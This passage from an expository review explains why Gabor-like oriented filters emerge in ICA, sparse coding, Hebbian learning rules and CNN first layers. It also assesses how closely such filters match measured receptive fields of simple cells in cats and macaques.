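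To find W, Bell and Sejnowski passed each output u through an S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which squashes it to between 0 and 1. They then maximised the joint entropy of the squashed outputs, a measure of how widely and evenly they spread over the available range. Joint entropy equals the sum of the outputs' individual entropies minus the information they share, so raising it tends to make each output fill its range evenly and to make the outputs independent. If the curve matches the cumulative distribution of the true sources, the maximum is exactly the ICA solution. The S-shaped curve suits sources with heavy tails, so using it builds in an assumption about heavy tails that is not explicit in the objective.

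The learning rule, with 𝟏 for the identity matrix, is

ΔW ∝ (𝟏 + (1 − 2y)uᵀ) W

Learning stops when the average of (2y − 1)uᵀ is the identity. Each squashed output y is then uncorrelated with the raw value u of every other output. Because y is a curved function of u, this condition depends on higher-order statistics of the pixels as well as their pairwise correlations. If y were a linear function of u, learning would stop at any whitening solution.

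Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, and whitened them to speed up learning. ICA then produced 144 filters, most of them localised and oriented. One responded to overall brightness, and some looked like small checkerboards. The outputs of the ICA filters, the dot-like whitening filters and the principal components all had heavy tails, but those of the ICA filters were the heaviest. Mean excess kurtosis was 10.04 for the ICA filters, 4.5 for the whitening filters and 3.74 for the principal components.

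Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were thin edge detectors at high spatial frequencies, whereas Olshausen and Field had found patterns at a range of scales. It would be easy to put this down to the difference between independence and sparsity. But when Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's filtered images, the basis functions became localised Gabor patches at several scales, much like those from sparse coding. At least part of the difference came from how each pair had prepared its photographs. (Neither set is a perfect match for the cortex. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites important differences between ICA's components and simple cells in macaques.)

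### One rule behind many models

Other algorithms give similar filters. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports 196 filters, fairly similar in appearance to ICA's, from a model that learns a probability distribution over whitened patches. Since so many objectives give similar filters, the choice of objective probably doesn't explain them.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, argue that these models share a learning rule. For a single model neuron with weights w and input x, the rule is

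Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the activity on both sides of it. Each weight changes in proportion to its input times a function f of the neuron's total input. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weight vector to a fixed length.

The function f combines a firing curve, which describes how strongly the neuron fires at a given input, with a plasticity curve, which describes how the change in its connections depends on that firing. Sparse coding with one neuron has a firing curve with a threshold and linear plasticity, while ICA has a linear firing curve and nonlinear plasticity. Brito and Gerstner also derived f for a realistic spiking neuron, using firing and plasticity curves fitted to recordings from the cortex. This f is roughly zero up to a threshold, then dips below zero, and then rises steeply.

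Let F be the integral of f. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(w·x) with respect to w is x f(w·x), so the rule moves the weights towards values that maximise the average of F(w·x). Statisticians call this projection pursuit, the search for a direction in which the data have an interesting distribution. If f(u) = u³, then F is u⁴/4. On whitened images, where the variance is the same in every direction, maximising the average of u⁴ means maximising kurtosis, as in the example with two sources. If f(u) = u, then F is u²/2 and the rule maximises variance. On raw images this gives the first principal component, but on whitened images it singles out no direction because the variance is the same in all of them.

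Brito and Gerstner trained single neurons on whitened 16 × 16 patches of natural images, with ten different functions.

| Function f | Where it comes from | What the neuron learned |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rectifier | Models of plasticity in the cortex | Localised, oriented filter |
| Linear rectifier | Sparse coding with the penalty \|x\| | Localised, oriented filter |
| Cauchy nonlinearity | Sparse coding with the penalty log(1 + x²) | Localised, oriented filter |
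| L₀ nonlinearity | Sparse coding with a fixed price per active unit | Localised, oriented filter |
| Negative sigmoid | ICA by maximising entropy | Localised, oriented filter |
| u³ | ICA by maximising kurtosis | Localised, oriented filter |
| −sin u | An arbitrary choice | Localised, oriented filter |
| u | Linear neuron with linear plasticity | No selectivity |
| \|u\| − 2 where positive, otherwise 0 | A symmetric function | Localised, not oriented |
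| −cos u | A symmetric function | Localised, not oriented |

Symmetric functions fail because the contributions of a patch and its negative cancel, which has little to do with tails. If f(u) = f(−u), then F(−u) = −F(u) up to a constant, and the average of F is zero whenever a patch and its negative are equally likely. Photographs are not quite symmetric in this way, but the remaining asymmetry is only enough to produce a spot-like filter, not an edge-like one.

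Reversing the sign of any of the first seven functions gave weights that looked like random noise. To predict which sign works, Brito and Gerstner defined a selectivity index:

SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(g)⟩) / σ_F

Here l is a Laplacian variable and g a Gaussian one, both with unit variance, and σ_F is a normalising factor. A positive index means that F has a higher average for the heavy-tailed Laplacian variable than for the Gaussian one. For f(u) = u³, the average of F is 1.5 for the Laplacian and 0.75 for the Gaussian, so the index is positive. For f(u) = u, both averages are 0.5 and the index is zero. Flipping the sign of f flips the sign of the index, so roughly half of all possible functions should be suitable. Some are suitable only with certain settings. A linear rectifier needs a threshold above zero, and a quadratic rectifier that starts to weaken connections at an input of 1 must start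 to strengthen them at an input below about 3.5.

So the learning rule matters mainly in whether it favours or avoids heavy tails. To check that the result wasn't an accident of training, Brito and Gerstner computed the average of F for five candidate filters: random noise, a fine grating, a coarse grating, a round centre-surround filter and a Gabor patch. The Gabor patch scored highest with all five functions tested (the first five in the table). Five candidates is not many, but training from random weights searches the whole space of filters, and it arrived at the same kind.

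How the images were prepared and how many neurons the network had mattered more than which suitable function was used. Olshausen and Field's filter flattens a spectrum in which amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, but amplitude in these photographs falls faster, which leaves extra variance at low frequencies. On images prepared with this filter, a network of four neurons learned broad patterns that filled most of the patch, much like principal components. More localised filters appeared with 50 neurons and with 1,000, where inhibition between neurons forced them to represent different things. On fully whitened images, a single neuron was enough to learn a localised filter. Larger networks also learned a wider range of shapes.

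Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, were particularly interested in overcomplete codes, which have more patterns than the input has dimensions. But Brito and Gerstner's single neuron learned a localised, oriented filter with no other neurons present and no restriction on how often it fired. Contrary to a common idea about sparse coding, competition between neurons explains why a population has a variety of such filters, but not why any one of them looks like a Gabor patch.

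The same account works for sound. Brito and Gerstner divided recordings of one man reading English into 400-millisecond segments and represented each as a grid of 20 time steps by 20 frequency bands. The learned receptive fields were localised in both time and frequency. They had longer-tailed responses than random or unlocalised filters and scored higher with all five functions. The account also held for two variations on vision. When the input came from model cells that already detected orientation, the neuron learned to prefer a single orientation across neighbouring positions. When the two eyes received unrelated patches, as with a severe squint, it learned a filter for one eye only.

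If nearly any rule that seeks heavy tails produces oriented filters from whitened photographs, then producing them is poor evidence that a model of the visual cortex uses the right rule. But this would be a very good explanation of why the filters recur, since different systems could learn them without having the same goal.

### Do oriented filters make a better code?

Sparse coding and ICA both grew out of the idea that the visual system removes redundancy from its input. If that is why the cortex has oriented filters, they should remove much more redundancy than other filters, but Bethge (2006) found in *Factorial coding of natural images* that they do not. For patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels, all the methods that remove pairwise correlations, including a randomly chosen whitening, came within 5 per cent of one another. Bethge put the extra gain from ICA at less than 2 per cent in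 every case.

Earlier studies had reported much larger gains, of about 20 per cent for grey images and over 100 per cent for colour. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, reused the dataset that had produced the largest of these figures. They measured redundancy as multi-information, the sum of the entropies of the individual outputs minus their joint entropy, which is zero if the outputs are independent. Random whitening removed 4.07 bits per dimension from colour images and 3.13 from grey ones. ICA removed another 0.13 and 0.08 bits, or 3.20 and 2.39 per cent of the total. The gain from ICA was also small with larger patches. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier figures or find the source of the discrepancy.

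This can be true even though Bell and Sejnowski found nearly three times as much kurtosis with ICA as with PCA. Kurtosis depends heavily on a few very large responses, while entropy depends on all of them, so filters can differ greatly in kurtosis even when describing a typical output takes nearly the same number of bits.

Eichhorn and colleagues also found that ICA's central assumption, that the sources are independent, is wrong for photographs. An even mixture of 48 independent Laplacian sources would have an excess kurtosis of 3/48, or about 0.06, and would be almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian. Random whitening filters mix the ICA outputs in roughly this way, yet their responses to real images are close to Laplacian. When Eichhorn and colleagues made the ICA outputs independent by shuffling each one separately across patches, the random filters' responses became nearly Gaussian.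 The ICA outputs for real images therefore tend to be large together, as they would if they all rose and fell with local contrast.

A model with only two parameters captures this better than ICA does. It assumes that the whitened data have the same distribution in every direction, so that only the overall contrast of a patch matters. It improved the fit to grey images by 0.29 bits per dimension over random whitening, compared with 0.09 for ICA. If the model were exactly true, no rotation of the filters would have any advantage and ICA would have nothing to find, however heavy the tails. Similarly, *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) reports that small networks trained without a sparsity goal fail to learn localised filters from stretched versions of distributions that are the same in every direction.

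One reply is that a small share of the total redundancy can still matter. Most of the total comes from neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, and even the edges by which we recognise objects would look small by comparison. Eichhorn and colleagues take this point seriously but think their other results count against it. For the same reconstruction error, PCA needed up to 1 bit per dimension less than ICA. Patches generated from the ICA model also looked no more like photographs than patches generated from random whitening.

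Orientation seems to add little even when combined with contrast normalisation, a nonlinear operation that divides each response by the overall activity. In preliminary work that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, the combination improved results by about 10 per cent, but normalisation without oriented filters was only 2 per cent worse.

I think the best reply is that an algorithm that climbs towards a maximum will get there whether the maximum is 3 per cent or 300 per cent above its surroundings. The small gain therefore doesn't affect the explanation of why sparse coding and ICA arrive at Gabor-like filters, but it does undermine the further claim that animals have such filters because they remove so much redundancy.

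### When noise changes the answer

All of these models learn cortex-like filters directly from nearly noiseless pixels. Real eyes are noisy, and the cells that carry signals out of the retina have round, centre-surround receptive fields. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, added noise to both the pixels and the neurons' responses, and adjusted the filters and response curves of 100 model neurons to maximise the information about the image, minus a penalty for every spike.

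With realistic amounts of noise, the best filters for unwhitened photographs were centre-surround. Of these, 41 had a bright centre and 59 had a dark one, and the dark-centred filters were smaller, as they are in the primate retina. The results also show that filter shape can make a large difference to a code. In noisy conditions, the oriented filters that the model had learned under low noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image than the centre-surround filters, or needed about 50 per cent more spikes to transmit the same amount.

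In Karklin and Simoncelli's model, lowering the pixel noise alone made the centre-surround filters smaller. Oriented, localised filters appeared only when the response noise was also low. If the model has as many neurons as pixels, its learning rule for the filters becomes that of ICA as both kinds of noise approach zero.

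## How well do they describe cells in the visual cortex?

A Gabor function fits the receptive fields of simple cells about as closely as the recordings can show. The early sparse coding and ICA models match the cortex less well, because they miss many of the receptive field shapes found in real cells. More fundamentally, a linear filter of any shape leaves much of V1's response to photographs unexplained.

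### The fit in cats

Jones and Palmer (1987) ran the classic test of the Gabor description on simple cells in cats. They mapped each cell's receptive field with small spots of light at many positions, and separately mapped its tuning with gratings of many orientations and spatial frequencies. If a cell adds up light linearly, the Fourier transform of its receptive field predicts its tuning.

They then fitted a two-dimensional Gabor function to the receptive field by least squares. The remaining error had no spatial structure, and they couldn't distinguish it statistically from random error. The tuning maps did not allow such a strict test, but Gabor functions also fitted them with small, unstructured errors. Estimates of most parameters from the two maps were highly correlated, as they should be if the cells are roughly linear.

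A test like this can only reject a function whose errors are larger than the noise in the recordings, so other functions of nearly the same shape, such as derivatives of a Gaussian, might also pass. Jones and Palmer went further and concluded that an optimal strategy had evolved for sampling images in space and spatial frequency at once. The fit only weakly supports this, because every Gabor function (strictly, in its complex-valued form) minimizes joint uncertainty, whether it has one visible stripe or twenty. Optimality in this sense can't explain why cells have some of these shapes and not others.

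### Stripes and blobs in monkeys

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, recorded from cells in V1 of anaesthetised macaques to find the shapes of their receptive fields. He showed the animals a random sequence of gratings that differed in orientation, spatial frequency and phase. For each cell, he weighted the gratings by how strongly they correlated with the spikes that followed, then added them up to produce a picture of the receptive field. The picture depended on the delay between grating and spike, so he used the delay at which it was strongest, which was 74 milliseconds for one of the cells he illustrates.

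Eye movements, which occur even in paralysed animals, can spoil this method. If a cell prefers 4 cycles per degree, its light stripes are 15 minutes of arc apart, so an eye movement of 2 minutes of arc shifts the pattern by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach discarded 37 of his 107 measurements because the eyes or the fits looked unstable, which left 70 cells. He also excluded cells whose phase drifted during the response, most of which were selective for the direction of motion.

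Gabor functions fitted the remaining cells well. Ringach summarised the shape of each fit with two numbers:

nx = σx f and ny = σy f

Here σx and σy are the widths of the Gaussian envelope across and along the stripes, and f is the spatial frequency, so nx and ny are those widths measured in cycles of the grating. For example, a filter with a wavelength of 8 pixels and an envelope width of 4 pixels across the stripes and 8 along them has nx = 0.5 and ny = 1. Moving, rotating or enlarging a filter, or shifting its phase, doesn't change either number, so a plot of ny against nx compares only the filters' shapes.

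The table gives three examples, calculated from the Gabor formula for a round envelope (nx = ny) with a light central stripe. It gives the depth of the dark flanks as a percentage of the centre's height. The last column compares the response to a grating at right angles to the preferred orientation with the response to the same grating at the preferred orientation.

| nx and ny | Distance from the origin of the plot | Depth of the dark flanks | Response at right angles |
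|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.4% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 63% | under 0.1% |

The first of these filters is a round blob. Its response barely changes with orientation, and it responds more strongly to uniform light than to a grating of its own nominal frequency. It is neither oriented nor band-pass, so it isn't Gabor-like, even though a Gabor function describes it perfectly.

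Ringach's cells lay roughly along a single curve in this plot, from blobs near the origin to cells with several long stripes further out. Their median distance from the origin was 0.43. The filter with nx = 0.5 and ny = 1, the kind of striped patch usually used to illustrate a Gabor function, is at 1.12, so it is much stripier than a typical cell's receptive field. Jones and Palmer's cat cells fell in a similar region, perhaps with slightly fewer stripes. Ringach suggests that the difference could arise because Jones and Palmer used small spots of light, which may be too weak to reveal the edges of a receptive field if the cell has a threshold.

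The phases were more surprising, because every earlier study of cats had found them spread uniformly. The macaque cells instead clustered around the two symmetrical cases, a stripe in the centre (even) and a light and a dark stripe side by side (odd). Blobs are necessarily even, and sharply tuned cells tended to be odd. Ringach tested his method on simulated cells and found that it did not create the clusters. He could not say whether cats differ from monkeys or the earlier measurements were too noisy to show the pattern.

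### What the early models missed

Ringach put the filters from ICA and sparse coding on the same plot. For sparse coding he used simulated receptive fields, which he obtained by probing the trained network as an experimenter would probe a cell. He did this because a pattern that helps rebuild an image is not the same as the weights that detect it.

The ICA filters nearly all landed in one small area of the plot, so they were nearly copies of one another at different positions, angles and sizes. The sparse coding filters were more varied. But both sets lay to the right of most real cells, meaning they had too many stripes, and neither had many filters near the origin, where the blobs are. The sparse coding filters did tend to be odd-symmetric, like the sharply tuned cells.

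Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf had judged ICA more favourably in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells in primary visual cortex* (1998). Their ICA filters matched macaque simple cells well in length, aspect ratio and how sharply they were tuned for orientation and spatial frequency. The preferred spatial frequencies did not match. Simple cells vary a lot in scale, whereas the ICA filters clustered near the finest detail the pixel grid could represent.

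Ringach's ICA filters came from the same research group, so the difference between the two findings needs some explanation. The earlier study used one-dimensional profiles of the cells and compared one property at a time. Two populations can have similar histograms for each property and still combine the properties differently. Ringach's plot also leaves out size by design, so the mismatch in scale and the missing blobs are separate failures.

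Ringach did not think his results ruled out the principle behind these models. The models' filters depend on which images researchers choose, how they prepare them, and whether they use stills or film, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly. Bell and Sejnowski's test with Olshausen's images showed that preparation alone can change the scale of ICA's filters considerably.

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, changed the definition of sparseness instead. They called the usual kind "soft", because it limits how active neurons are but not how many of them are active. Under the penalty log(1 + x²), a coefficient of 0.1 costs only 0.01, so a code can contain a great many small coefficients at almost no cost. Under "hard" sparseness, every active neuron costs the same amount, θ, however active it is:

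E = ½ Σ (x − x̂)² + θ × (number of active neurons)

The first term is the reconstruction error, as in ordinary sparse coding. If only one neuron is available, its pattern has unit length, and the pattern matches the image with strength c, then using the neuron lowers this term by c²/2. The neuron is therefore worth using only if c²/2 is greater than θ, which for θ = 0.5 requires a match stronger than 1. As a result, neurons are either silent or substantially active.

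When many patterns overlap, finding the best set of active neurons is a combinatorial problem that is impractical to solve exactly, so Rehn and Sommer approximated the solution with a network in which neurons with similar receptive fields compete. They then adjusted the patterns of the active neurons to reduce the remaining error. They trained the network on whitened 16 × 16 pixel patches, with three times as many neurons as input dimensions. The resulting receptive fields were more varied than those of soft sparse coding, and Rehn and Sommer report that the distribution of shapes accurately matches the one found in cats and monkeys.

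Rehn and Sommer built this model to explain data Ringach had already published, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be. Hard sparseness may also not be the only way to get the variety of shapes. Codes with four times as many neurons as pixels show a similar range under the softer penalty |x|, at least by eye, and Karklin and Simoncelli's noisy model learned round filters with no change to the definition of sparseness. The cortex also has far more neurons per input than these simulations. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 cortical neurons analyse the signals from a 14 × 14 array of input fibres, a ratio of roughly 500 to one.

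Matching the distribution of receptive-field shapes in V1 is a much harder test of a model than producing Gabor-like filters, and the best-known models failed it.

### What a linear filter leaves out

Ringach, like Jones and Palmer, studied simple cells, which experimenters identify partly by their nearly linear behavior. V1 also contains complex cells, which respond to both light and dark stripes of the right orientation almost anywhere in their receptive fields. A single linear filter can't do that, because reversing the contrast of an image reverses the sign of the filter's response.

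In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field estimated that models explained about 15 per cent of V1, leaving 85 per cent unexplained. They multiplied the share of the response that models could explain in recorded cells by the share of V1's cells that such recordings represent, and put both shares at under half. The estimate is very rough because neither share is well known. But the recordings are a biased sample, because electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells and experimenters have tended to keep the ones with clear tuning.

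Imaging methods that record from hundreds of neighbouring cells at once reduce that bias. Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex Revealed by Large-Scale Two-Photon Imaging*, found many cells in the upper layers of V1 that preferred corners, curves, crosses and similar patterns to plain bars or gratings. These preferences are a problem for the Gabor description. Among all patches with the same total contrast (the sum of the squared pixel values), a linear filter responds most strongly to a copy of itself. If a cell were a Gabor filter followed by a threshold, no corner could drive it more strongly than the best striped patch of equal contrast. The conclusion depends on having tested bars and gratings close to the cell's real optimum, because a corner could easily drive the cell more strongly than a badly chosen grating.

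Models that predict responses to photographs lead to a similar conclusion. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena and colleagues used the outputs of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, to predict the firing of single cells in awake macaques. The network's fifth convolutional layer worked best, accounting for about half of the variance that any model could explain. That layer's predictions were better than those of a bank of Gabor filters with added nonlinearities, and much better than those of a single linear filter followed by a nonlinearity.

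Part of the fifth layer's advantage over VGG-19's earlier layers may come from the size of the image region its units cover. The network uses 3 × 3 kernels, so a first-layer filter covers only 3 × 3 pixels, while a fifth-layer unit, after two stages of pooling, covers 24 × 24. The result therefore does not by itself show that V1 is five steps deep. The advantage over the Gabor bank is more informative, since the bank's filters were not confined to 3 pixels. It suggests that V1 cells combine oriented signals in ways that the standard models leave out.

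The receptive-field maps can still be accurate, because a Gabor function can describe the linear part of a cell's behaviour well even if that part accounts for a modest share of the cell's response to a photograph.

### An untrained network that seemed to match V1

Many comparisons between networks and brains use functional MRI and representational similarity analysis instead of examining filters. Functional MRI measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher calculates how different the patterns of voxel responses are for every pair of images, does the same for the responses of a network's units, and correlates the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that the brain and the network treat the same pairs of images as similar.

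In 2026 Leutenegger used this method to compare four learning rules: backpropagation (the standard method), feedback alignment (which sends errors back through fixed random weights), predictive coding (which learns from local prediction errors), and a rule based on the timing of spikes. He applied each rule to the same small convolutional design and compared the results with three people's responses to 720 photographs. He also included an untrained network with random weights. The table gives the results for all five networks, along with the stripiness of their first-layer filters (strongest frequency ÷ average).

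| Training | Test images classified correctly | Similarity to V1 | Stripiness of filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | 1.73 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.027 | 1.79 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 1.99 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 1.73 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 1.82 |

The untrained network, which classified images no better than chance, matched V1 best. None of the rules produced clearly Gabor-like filters, but the kernels were only 3 pixels wide, so this is little evidence about the rules.

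The untrained network's apparent advantage over a trained one in matching V1 disappeared in a follow-up within the year. That advantage would have meant that the match owed more to the convolutional design than to anything the network had learned. Leutenegger had trained the networks on images 32 pixels wide but tested them on images 224 pixels wide. In the follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) tested them at 32 pixels too, and the untrained and trained networks scored almost the same, 0.045 and 0.046. He also tried replacing the network with a single number for each photograph, its average brightness, which scored 0.054, about as well as the best network.

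Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then traced the advantage to how he had normalised the brain data. Some voxels respond more than others to every image, and this shared profile can hide the differences between images. Suppose three voxels respond to one image with (1, −2, 1) and to another with (−1, 2, −1), giving a correlation of −1. Adding a shared profile of (5, 0, −5) changes the patterns to (6, −2, −4) and (4, 2, −6), which have a correlation of 0.79. With the profile left in, the calculated difference between two images depends largely on how strongly each one activates V1 as a whole, which partly reflects its contrast.

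The untrained network's responses had a similar structure, and more strongly than the trained network's did. Removing the common profile from the brain data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then tested a second dataset, with eight people and 515 images. Under its standard normalisation, the trained network was slightly ahead. He predicted that the untrained network would lead on the raw data, and it did, by 0.116, in all eight people. That lead disappeared when he removed the effects of overall response strength from both sides of the comparison. The explanation is not quite complete, because the untrained network keeps a small lead in the first dataset under a different distance measure that the common profile can't affect.

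Leutenegger also used a more direct method, predicting each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Constant differences between voxels don't affect this method. The trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both datasets, whether he averaged the first layer's outputs over the whole image or kept some of their spatial layout. But a much simpler model, which used only the brightness and local contrast in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, did better than both networks. In the second dataset, its correlation was 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

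In the first dataset, Leutenegger tested a bank of Gabor filters with the same method. It never scored above 0.021, while brightness and contrast reached 0.111. Recordings from single cells show directly that V1 has Gabor-like cells, so the low score doesn't count against them. A voxel pools cells of many orientations and phases, so much of what distinguishes one Gabor filter from another probably averages out, leaving overall contrast. A high score for a network is likewise weak evidence that it has V1's filters. Two systems can represent the same photographs as alike simply because both respond more to high contrast.

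Such scores can still rule out models, and they are more informative when a model beats simple baselines like brightness and contrast under several reasonable analyses. Measured receptive fields are much better evidence for the narrower claim that networks and V1 have the same kind of filter.

### Other animals

Ferrets and tree shrews, like cats and monkeys, have orientation-selective cells in the visual cortex, arranged so that neighbouring cells prefer similar orientations. Mice and rats also have orientation-selective cells, but those with different preferences are mixed together. Wallabies have them too, which suggests that the trait, or at least the tendency to develop it, goes back to a common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals. Many mammals have some orientation-selective cells before their eyes open, so inheritance contributes to their development.

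Biologists call traits homologous if they were inherited from a common ancestor, and analogous if they evolved separately in response to similar demands. If the simple cells of cats and monkeys are homologous, counting them as two instances of the pattern would exaggerate how often it has arisen.

Barn owls are a better candidate for a second instance. They have orientation-selective cells in the Wulst, a forebrain region that handles vision, and the ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago. The Wulst and the mammalian cortex develop from related parts of the embryonic brain, so the tissue may be homologous even if the selectivity evolved twice. The case for separate origins is stronger for insects, because honeybees and dragonflies have orientation-selective neurons behind compound eyes, in brains with nothing like a cortex.

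However, orientation selectivity is only one of the three properties of a Gabor-like filter, and an elongated receptive field without opposing flanks would also have it. Most of the evidence for birds and insects comes from measuring how responses change as a bar or grating rotates. Much less of it consists of fitted receptive fields like those measured by Jones and Palmer and by Ringach.

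## Why do networks trained only to classify produce them?

Sparse coding and ICA favour heavy-tailed responses. A classifier's training objective only penalises wrong answers, yet AlexNet still learned striped filters. The spatial frequencies that a first layer favours probably depend mostly on the images and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce errors), rather than on how much edge filters help the network recognise objects. There is a partial explanation for why the filters are local, but hardly any for why they are oriented.

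### The energy profile

Comparing filters one by one is awkward, because two networks can cover the same ground with different filters. Rhea Chowers and Yair Weiss avoided the problem in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* by measuring the whole bank at once. They took the principal components u₁, u₂, … of image patches, which are roughly gratings of different spatial frequencies, and measured how strongly a bank of K filters responds to each one:

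eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ·uᵢ)²

The values e₁, e₂, … make up the bank's energy profile. A 3 × 3 filter in three colours has 27 weights, so the profile of a bank of such filters has 27 entries. Chowers and Weiss compared networks by correlating their profiles, so the order of the filters and their overall strength don't affect the comparison.

Random starting weights have a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile had a hump, with most of the energy at middle frequencies and little at the lowest and highest. The table gives the correlations for VGG11, an 11-layer relative of VGG16, on CIFAR-10, the similar 100-class CIFAR-100, and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs.

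| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

These numbers are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because any two smooth humps with nearby peaks correlate strongly. The kernels were also only 3 pixels wide, too small for a recognisable Gabor patch. But the last row shows that the hump isn't there at the start, and networks with 7 × 7 kernels trained on ImageNet also had consistent profiles.

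### Does the hump help with classification?

Training to classify objects could plausibly explain these filters. Fine detail in photographs is often noise, and the broadest variations in brightness often come from the lighting, so a network trained to recognise objects should respond most to variations at intermediate scales. Chowers and Weiss tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they gave every training image a random label. A large network can memorise such labels, but no feature is especially good for recognising a class whose members have nothing in common. The profile was almost the same as with true labels (fourth row of the table).

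Second, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights, with its flat profile, and trained the rest of the network on CIFAR-10. In deep VGGs, this barely changed accuracy or the training objective, on either training or new images. Only the shallower networks did noticeably worse. Later layers can evidently compensate for a random first layer, so there is no particular reason to expect a method that searched for good weights without gradient descent to arrive at the hump.

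Yosinski and colleagues had found that random first-layer filters do lower accuracy, in an eight-layer network much like AlexNet. The two results are probably compatible. VGG's first layer produces 64 responses for every pixel, which holds three colour values. That is about 21 responses per value, so later layers can recover nearly anything from random filters. AlexNet's first layer moves four pixels at a time, so it produces 96 responses for every 4 × 4 block of pixels, which holds 48 colour values. That is two responses per value, and the nonlinearity sets half of them to zero, so the choice of filters matters more.

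The frozen-layer result is also limited even for VGG, because a network that can do without the learned profile may still benefit from it during training. Gradient descent changes a weight only because the change lowers the error at that moment. But the result with random labels makes it hard to believe that the benefit has much to do with recognising objects.

### Where the hump comes from

Chowers and Weiss worked out the profile for a network simple enough to solve. It has one layer of K filters, no nonlinearity, and a single output that adds up the filters' responses, averaged over the image. If p̄ is the average patch of an image and w̄ is the average filter, the output is

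ŷ = K p̄·w̄

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the label y. Only the average filter appears in the output, so the gradient is the same for every filter and it is enough to follow w̄. Leaving out constant factors, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

w̄(t) = w̄(t−1) − η (A w̄(t−1) − b)

where A is the average of p̄p̄ᵀ over the training images and b is the average of p̄y. If different patches in an image are uncorrelated, A has the same principal components as the patches, and each component of w̄ evolves separately. Take one component, along which the patches have variance λ². Let a be the component of w̄ and β the component of b. Then

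a(t) = (1 − ηλ²) a(t−1) + ηβ

Starting from zero, this is a geometric series, which adds up to

a(t) = β (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ²

That leaves β, the average over training images of the label multiplied by the patch component. If the two are uncorrelated, the products nearly cancel and only a chance residue remains. Stronger components fluctuate more, so the residue's typical size is proportional to λ. Substituting λ for β gives the profile:

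e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ

The profile depends only on the variance of the image patches, the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the labels. The table gives its value for a strong, a moderate and a weak component, with η = 0.005.

| Steps t | λ = 10 (low frequency) | λ = 1 (middle) | λ = 0.1 (high frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
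| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

At 100 steps the middle frequency has the most energy. The low-frequency component has a large variance, so the network learns its weight almost at once, but that weight only needs to be small. The high-frequency component needs a large weight, which the network learns very slowly. Stopping at any ordinary time therefore leaves a peak in the middle, and the peak moves towards higher frequencies as training continues. With unlimited training the profile becomes 1/λ, which is whitening, because each component, with standard deviation λ and weight 1/λ, then contributes the same variance. Ordinary training partly whitens the input, even though whitening is not part of the network's objective.

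One step of the proof is weak because it treats the residue β as settling at its typical size when there are enough data. As data are added, the spread of β's size shrinks only in proportion to the size itself, staying at about three quarters of it. The formula therefore describes a typical profile, and a single run of the linear network could differ from it considerably. Real classifiers have many outputs, which may average out some of this noise.

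### Does the formula hold for real networks?

The derivation assumes a linear network and labels that are uncorrelated with the patches. The second assumption is reasonable for photographs. Chowers and Weiss found correlations near zero for every class and component in CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A small patch of fur or sky gives very little information about which of ten classes the photograph belongs to.

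Despite the first assumption, the formula also fits real networks. Its average correlation with their profiles was 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random weights. The correlations are this high partly because Chowers and Weiss fixed the learning rate and chose the number of steps that best fitted each profile, regardless of the actual number. A separate check, which needed no fitting, measured the correlation between colour values 10 pixels apart. This correlation is above 0.5 in the original images, and random filters leave it almost unchanged. Trained first layers reduced it to about 0.2, while complete whitening would reduce it to zero.

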